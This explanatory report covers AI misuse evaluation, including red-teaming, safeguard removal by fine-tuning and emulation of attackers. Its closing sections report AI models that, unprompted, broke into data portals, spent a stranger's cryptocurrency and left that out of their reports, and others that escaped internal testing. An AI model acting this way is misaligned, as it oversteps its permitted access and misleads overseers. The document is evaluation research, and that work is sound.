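A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues account for this by imagining a gambler who bets before each test that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little after each test that shows nothing new and loses more after each one that does. If the true chance is above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake does grow that much, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold, no matter how often they checked the results.

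They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and software had grouped them into 538 kinds. The chance that a session would bring a new kind of failure started at around 15%. Certifying that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Even after that much testing, up to one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues add that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage from unseen failures if a single one, too rare to detect, could do unlimited harm.

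### Attackers do not draw at random

Every limit so far assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. That assumption may not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless some assumption connects the two.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in ten million. A run of 10,000 random tests would almost certainly be clean, and the 0.03% limit would be correct, since the true rate is 3,000 times lower. But an attacker who finds the one bad prompt can reuse it and share it with others, and the model will fail every time they use it.

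Attackers may not need to search hard, because they can get past many refusals by repeating the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When they took only the model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

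Rewording had an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective paraphrase. The models were small, and developers' safeguards might have blocked some of these answers. Still, a benchmark containing only the original question would not have revealed the problem.

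Böhme states a similar restriction for fuzzing. The estimated risk applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's, and only to flaws that the tester's tool can reach and detect. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate doesn't cover that flaw.

Testers can also search for failures, but this undermines the statistics because the trials are no longer independent. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. With *n* = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which is practically no limit. When a skilled search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on the quality of the search.

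Extra tests also don't help find an ability that the testing method doesn't bring out. Ten thousand more runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its original supporting software would have given a more precise estimate of its low score on buffer overflows, but would not have shown how well it would do with Project Naptime. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model that definitely has the ability and reporting how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish this figure.

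### Forecasting rare behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Recording only a pass or fail for each prompt discards useful information, because one refused prompt might have a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each prompt and examines how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

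They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, for instance, they can see how risky the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000 are, then project how risky the worst in 100,000 would be.

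To check the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small subsets to predict how risky the worst prompt in much larger subsets would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and across all the settings they tried, 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole answers but misses answers that give the same information in different words.

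Measuring a one-in-10,000 event directly takes tens of thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

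Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split will usually put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. Jones and colleagues likewise draw their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and assume that attackers don't adapt to the model. Both methods extrapolate to more inputs of the same sort, so neither can predict what happens when someone invents a new sort of attack.

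OpenAI addresses the problem by making the test inputs as close as possible to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then look for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model used. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, which shows whether the tests predicted its behaviour correctly.

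The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the categories that both methods cover, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

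More data alone would do little to reveal the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. They acknowledge that this method could still miss dangers from new abilities that old conversations never call on.

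### Claims that survive

A clean result can support a claim about ordinary use. A developer that samples 10,000 recent conversations at random and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than about one in 3,300 conversations of this kind. Kaur wants developers to publish such limits instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs. These limits are useful for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a database. They are much less useful for weapons, because the users of most concern are few and unrepresentative, and even one failure could be unacceptable.

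Coverage tests can also catch known failures that return. Developers can keep every test that once caught a problem and rerun it on each new model version. This doesn't require a complete list, and the test can reproduce the original failure instead of relying on a proxy. As with OpenAI's decoy test, a pass may not carry over to other situations, so developers should also try new wordings and settings.

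The remaining use is comparing models, which takes more data than people might expect. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% in a new model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%, although a clean run on those prompts is good evidence that a single model's failure rate is below 1%.

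Comparisons between models can also depend on how often testers repeat each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by a factor of ten or more in the failures they produce at scale. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests when sampled once per request. After 10,000 samples per request, the figures were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

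## How do evaluators emulate a motivated attacker?

A random sample of prompts is a poor guide to what an attacker could do by choosing prompts deliberately, trying for weeks and paying for better tools. Adversary emulation starts with that attacker and has five steps:

1. Evaluators choose an attacker, such as a novice, a team of experts or a state.
2. They fix the attacker's skill, money, time and access to the model.
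3. They choose a goal and decide in advance what will count as reaching it.
4. They try to reach the goal with the model's help, or recruit other people to try.
5. They judge how far the attempt got and how much the model contributed.

The attacker that evaluators choose to emulate affects what is worth measuring. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated cyberattacks, comes with a four-level scale of attackers. People with almost no technical knowledge leave the planning and troubleshooting to the model, so evaluators want to know whether it makes an attack possible at all. Junior practitioners use the model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts could carry out the attack without the model, so the hours it saves them are a better measure. A state team builds the model into its own systems, which makes it the hardest attacker to emulate.

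An attacker's access matters as much as their skill. An attacker who uses a commercial service has to get past its refusals and monitoring, and the company can close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download them and train the model further. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove the model's safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but it takes only one group to do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Evaluators of an open-weight model therefore have reason to emulate a strong attacker even if they mostly worry about weak ones.

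For the last step, evaluators need a baseline to compare the attempt with. They can use a group of people working without the model, or other models and tools the attacker could already get.

### Training gpt-oss as an attacker would

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model before release to emulate such an attacker.

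The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialised data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so has a reason to start from OpenAI's model. To estimate the worst case, the team used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards the results the trainers want. Here it rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

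The team then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser more effectively and to answer specialist question sets, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, giving it a command line and a browser. They kept the hardest, professional-level puzzles for the final test.

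For comparison, the team used three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. In the biology tests, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker could use after getting around its safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run a further set of biology tests.

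| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Level with the best or ahead |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | No comparison |

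Retraining improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after being trained on that skill.

The cybersecurity scores barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped with only about 4% of them. Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which have little to do with hacking. The team also tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

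The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Whether that many attempts is practical depends on the attacker. Someone searching published software for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably can't. A coverage evaluation would record the same success rate for both.

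The team gave none of the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from them. Equal training would probably have closed some of the gap, which means the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate how much gpt-oss added to the models already available. But it doesn't show how dangerous the whole group had become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a high level.

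The imagined attacker might also have done better than OpenAI did, because OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its supporting software was basic, and it didn't try to restore the hazardous biology material it had filtered out of the original training data. The team copied an attacker's preparations in detail but didn't carry out a full attack. It measured most of the results with separate proxy tasks, much as a coverage team would. Only the simulated networks required a whole operation, and every model failed those when given no hints.

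OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

### Later open-weight releases

The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026 and tested it on private software tasks drawn from the company's own work. Ergo passed 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, passed 58.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, passed 55.3%. These tasks don't measure dangerous abilities, but the results suggest that o3, which is older than GPT-5.5, is no longer a useful benchmark for the abilities of models an attacker can download.

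The method has lasted better than the results. In a framework from the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Developers have differed in how ambitious an attacker they emulate. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The retrained versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This test covers an attacker who removes the model's refusals, while the attacker OpenAI emulated also trained the model in the dangerous subject.

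Some developers have instead tried to limit what attackers can do with a model by filtering its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its model's training data before publishing the weights. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. A determined attacker would try to train the lost ability back in, so evaluators need to try this too. For open-weight models of proteins, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering was effective and selective but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

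Developers can also delay the release of the weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the delay, real users and defenders can find problems that evaluators emulating an attacker would miss.

### Trials with a control group

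If the attacker is a novice, evaluators can recruit novices. In an uplift trial, they divide the participants at random, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources, and set both the same task. The uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the fractions of the first and second groups that succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more capable to begin with.

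Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All participants received four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to one of two groups, both with internet access. One group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while software blocked AI tools for the other 76. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

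The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers preregistered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome.

Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

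A count of successes leaves out the progress of people who nearly finished, so Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the group with AI. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate with AI was typically about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

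The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people in each group. If 6.6% succeed without a model and twice as many succeed with it, *n* is about 320, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The harder and more realistic the task, the fewer people complete it and the larger the trial has to be.

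Such trials are already expensive. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of nearly 23,000 paid hours, on top of the costs of the laboratory, materials and staff. They are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users might do better. Unlike a real attacker, their participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

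Trials on a computer are cheaper and can give very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

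Both studies used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones, but the work they tested differed more. A model can answer a written question, but a person in a laboratory still has to keep cells alive. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual technique. A developer that ran only the computer trial would probably overestimate how much its model helps a novice make something.

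The novices were not very good at using the models, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although they could have used one to ask about what they were seeing. Such limited use is realistic if the attacker is an ordinary novice, but a novice with more practice might get considerably more out of the same model.

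### Experts in the attacker's role

Expert red teaming needs only a few specialists and is much quicker than an uplift trial. Specialists are good stand-ins for a skilled attacker because they notice wrong answers, ask better follow-up questions, and can stop once they have seen enough. They don't represent novices well, since a novice might follow a wrong answer for a week. They also can't easily set aside what they already know to judge how much the model would have taught someone else. Without a control group, they can offer only an informed opinion of the uplift.

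Emulating a motivated attacker mainly requires specialists' time and the access they need. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, and only one, FAR.AI, tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The other three looked at general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, and loss of control.

Outside testers may have to work quickly. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and completed its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested a version without biological safeguards, so it didn't have to spend time getting around refusals. Eighteen days is enough for benchmarks and interviews with a model, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

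### Scenarios built from real incidents

A model with the right tools can attempt an entire cyberattack on a simulated network, so evaluators can emulate one without human participants. The difficulty is building a network and a story that resemble a real attack without copying one described in the model's training data.

Irregular bases CyScenarioBench on real incidents. It works out what decisions the attackers made and what limited them, then maps these as an attack tree. The root is the attacker's goal, the branches are different ways to reach it, and each step is marked with the skills and conditions it requires. Irregular then builds a new environment in which the same kinds of decisions arise. The environment may contain working websites, defensive software that reacts to intruders, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

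The tests come at three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes. Suppose a model can map the company's network, collect a password and copy a database, but always loses track of which password opens which machine. It would pass the tasks but fail the path, which is the kind of failure Irregular wants to find.

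The levels also solve a problem that arose with gpt-oss, where evaluators couldn't tell which models came close because all of them scored zero on the full network. Results on paths and tasks show where each model stopped, much as the 22 smaller steps did in the laboratory trial. Irregular also records the type of failure, such as choosing the wrong branch or following an unproductive plan.

Scenarios like these take a lot of work to design, and each covers only one kind of target. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't reproduce all the complexity of a real company, that its measures of how errors build up are still coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together. The last gap is serious because agents passed messages to one another in the Hugging Face break-in.

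### What actually holds attackers back

Realistic tests cost more than lists of puzzles, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives a reason to prefer them. Risk depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage they would do with it, and a test score measures neither. Attackers adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, requires little skill, or helps them avoid detection. They may ignore a tool that performs well if it relieves none of the difficulties that limit them now.

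Their main example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models could write convincing fraudulent emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group did see a sudden drop that year, when a company that gave away internet domain names closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited attackers. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. They cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley's argument that some fraudsters write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

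This evidence is suggestive at best. Counts of reported phishing can't be used to tell who wrote the emails or how many victims paid, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The general point doesn't depend on this example, and it is also Rodriguez and colleagues' reason for focusing on bottlenecks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also argue that evaluators should copy attackers' habits. In a small study, they wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask in the middle of a job, phrased neutrally and with no mention of crime. The three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of these questions, but with only 8% to 34% of the requests in an existing benchmark, which made the criminal purpose obvious. A developer using only the older benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well its model's refusals worked. The models'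 answers to the neutral questions were correct between a third and just over half of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because this help sped up people who already had some skill but gave them no new method of attack.

Their recommendations describe how to emulate an adversary. Evaluators should study documented attacks, measure how well attackers do without AI and with their existing tools, and estimate what each approach would cost. If a model can do two hours of a skilled person's work for two dollars, an attack that wasn't worth the effort may become profitable, even though the model is no better than the person.

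One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will want. An ability that looks useless today may become dangerous when prices fall or someone builds better software around it, and broad testing would give earlier warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need a way to set priorities.

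The espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 has strengthened the objection. The attackers let a model run much of the operation, which few had done before. An emulation that faithfully copied earlier attackers would have had people make most of the decisions that the model made. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the attacker's goal and budget fixed and letting the testers find their own way to use the model, as OpenAI did when it looked for the best way to retrain gpt-oss.

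## What does a failed emulated attack prove?

Suppose testers act as the talented undergraduate in Magic's policy and never get the company's customer records. The developer can then claim that anyone with no more skill, money, time or access than this attacker would probably fail too. The claim covers only one goal, one version of the model and the tools available at the time. It leaves out stronger attackers, so it is much easier to defend than a claim that nobody could misuse the model.

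In the earlier notation, *E* is the set of all methods for getting results from the model, *T* is the subset that testers try, and *s*(*e*) is the success rate under method *e*. Let *A* be the methods that the emulated attacker could find and afford. The claim requires that

max *s*(*e*) over *T* ≥ max *s*(*e*) over *A*.

If the testers' best method works at least as well as the attacker's best and still fails, the attacker will probably fail too. The testers don't need to come close to the best method in *E*, which may be one nobody has invented yet.

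The inequality depends on three premises: the testers are at least as capable as the attacker, they tried the routes the attacker would try, and the model's weights stay secure. The last premise matters because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, which adds methods to *A*.

### Matching the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, who have little money or expertise, but perhaps not states. Testers may not know how they compare with states, because information about states' abilities is classified. A state may also have better material to work with. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities on which a state could train the model.

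Barnett and Thiergart accept that a sophisticated attacker, such as a state with skilled hackers, might find it easier to carry out an attack directly than to use a model that doesn't greatly exceed human ability. But they add that even a model below human level could be worth the investment if it automated attacks on a scale that was impossible before.

Testers also have to match the attacker in time and determination. They are often more skilled than the people they imitate but have only a few weeks, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Extra skill may compensate for having less time, though nobody has measured how much. Goemans and colleagues ask whether participants in an uplift trial are as determined as a real attacker. A participant paid by the session may well give up sooner than an attacker who expects a ransom.

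Testers do have special access, such as to a helpful-only model, and Barnett and Thiergart think this access could be enough in principle. But in 2024 they considered it "extremely likely" that existing evaluations missed important threats or failed to bring out the models' abilities.

### Trying the attacker's routes

Evaluators need to try the attacker's best route, or another that works as well, but they don't need a list of every possible route. Some of the best routes may be secret. Goemans and colleagues note that governments don't always disclose methods of attack, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to learn about them. They also point out that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent around the model, and might achieve more that way than by chatting with it. Evaluators would have to test both.

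Real attackers can also choose their target. Suppose that, with the model's help, a certain attack works on one company in 100. A team that tests it on a single typical network will fail 99% of the time, but an attacker who tries it on 300 companies has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. The team's test fairly represents the risk from an attacker set on one particular company, but understates the risk from one who will accept any victim.

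### Keeping the weights secure

Evaluators benefit from special access only while attackers lack it. Barnett and Thiergart write that if someone steals or leaks the weights, attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators.

Current security is probably not good enough to rule this out for states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report from December 2026. According to the newspaper's sources, both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards were not meant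 to cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

Testers are therefore least able to match states, which are also the attackers most able to steal the weights. It is fairly safe to assume that testers can match amateurs and that amateurs won't have the weights, unless a thief publishes them.

Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers (distillation). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The copy may be weaker than the original, but its owner can retrain it freely.

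Developers can make a safety claim that doesn't depend on keeping the model's weights secure by emulating an attacker who already has them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the emulated attack fails, the claim still holds if the weights are stolen, provided the thief has no more money or expertise than the testers did.

### How the Common Criteria rate attackers

Makers of smartcards, operating systems and other security products already make claims of this kind under the Common Criteria, an international certification standard. A certificate at a given level means that the product resists attackers up to a stated "attack potential". The standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains how evaluators calculate attack potential by scoring each attack on five factors and adding up the points. The factors have fairly natural equivalents for an attacker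 who uses an AI model.

| Factor | Points | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less, up to 19 for more than six months | Time spent on the attack, including learning to use the model |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, up to 8 for experts in several fields | Skill in the subject and skill in working with models |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, up to 11 for closely guarded secrets | Knowledge of the model's training and safeguards |
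| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, up to 10 for access that is hard to get | Attempts possible before the developer closes the account |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools, up to 9 for several custom-made ones | Computing, supporting software and training data |

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything higher as Beyond High. Suppose an expert (6 points) can break a product in two months (7) with a few weeks of access (4), public information (0) and standard tools (0). The total is 17, which is Moderate. If no successful attack scores lower, the developer can claim that the product resists Enhanced-Basic attackers but not Moderate ones.

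The system also limits how much evaluators have to test. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), they don't have to test vulnerabilities that only an attacker above the assumed level could exploit. The attacker's level also determines how deeply they search for vulnerabilities. For the lower levels, evaluators need to know only what they could learn from security bulletins and mailing lists. For the higher levels, they also read conference papers and university theses, and the two highest require a planned, methodical examination of the product's design. If 30 days have passed since evaluators searched the public vulnerability databases, they should search again before finishing their report.

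An AI version would need two scores for each attack, one without the model and one with it, because the model partly replaces the attacker's expertise and time. Suppose that, with the model's help, a merely proficient person (3 points) could carry out the attack in the example in two weeks (2) with the same access (4). The total would fall from 17 to 9, and the attack's rating would drop from Moderate to Basic. A developer could promise that its model lowers no attack on critical infrastructure below 14 points, and evaluators would know how strong an attacker to emulate to check this.

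It would also have to separate the effort needed to find an attack from the effort needed to repeat it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores these separately and then adds them. For AI models, the sum could be misleading, because an expert might need a month to find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, but once the prompt is on the internet, a layman can copy it in a minute.

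Deciding how many points each factor deserves is harder. The Common Criteria state that their values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. They also note that vulnerabilities that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together. Smartcard evaluators can at least draw on long experience of attacks on similar products. AI evaluators have much less experience, and it goes out of date faster because a new model or better supporting software can cut a month of work to an afternoon.

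### Twenty failed teams

Even if all three premises hold, evaluators have to estimate the success rate from a small number of attempts. Suppose 20 independent teams, each as good as the attacker, make a full attempt and fail. By the formula for clean tests, the 95% upper limit on a team's chance of success is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

If 50 real teams then try, and each has a 13.9% chance, the probability that they all fail is

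(1 − 0.139)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0006.

At least one would almost certainly succeed, and the expected number of successes is about seven.

The true rate may be far below 13.9%. We can instead start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the 20 failures. The probability that all 50 real teams fail is then 21/71, or about 30%, so at least one success is still more likely than not. A developer with good independent reasons to expect a low rate could justify a more reassuring figure, but much of the reassurance would come from those reasons rather than from the 20 failures.

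To be 95% confident that the chance of even one success among the real teams is below 5%, a developer would need about 58 failed test teams for every real one, or roughly 2,900 for 50 real teams. Nobody will run an emulation on that scale. The test teams are also unlikely to be fully independent, since they will probably use the same software and have read the same advice on prompting.

One solution is to use testers who are clearly stronger than the attacker. If several teams of experts can't do something with a helpful-only model and a large budget, a novice with an ordinary account is much less likely than they are to manage it. Failure by twenty teams is also more reassuring if they all got stuck at the first step than if they all needed only one more password to reach the database.

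The number of real attackers matters as much as their strength. Testers can easily outdo novices, but there may be thousands of novices, so even a very small chance of success per person could be too high. There are few state attackers, but testers may be unable to match any of them.

### When the model is the attacker

The claim about weaker attackers assumes that testers can use an attacker's limits, such as skill or budget, to decide how much testing is enough. They can't do this if the model itself causes the harm, because there is no attacker. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and copied non-public records. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and didn't mention it in its report. Nobody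 was trying to misuse the models in either case.

In the notation above, *A* now includes every method the model could find for itself. The testers therefore have to come close to the best method in *E*, and they lose the benefit of making a narrower claim. Their special access also gives them less of an advantage than it does when they emulate criminals, who can be denied a helpful-only model, because the testers can't withhold a model's own abilities from it.

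The timing is different too. A developer can test a trained model for misuse and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal use, so a test before release might come too late. In *AISN #78*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe incidents at this stage, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

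Developers can create a partial stopping point by restricting the model's tools, running time and network access, and testing what it can do within those restrictions. But they can't limit its skill in the same way, and the restrictions may fail, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The inability argument

In a safety case, developers can use failed attacks as evidence for an inability argument, which holds that the system can't cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an early sketch of such a case. It breaks the claim down into capability "red lines" and calls for evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for systems in the near future.

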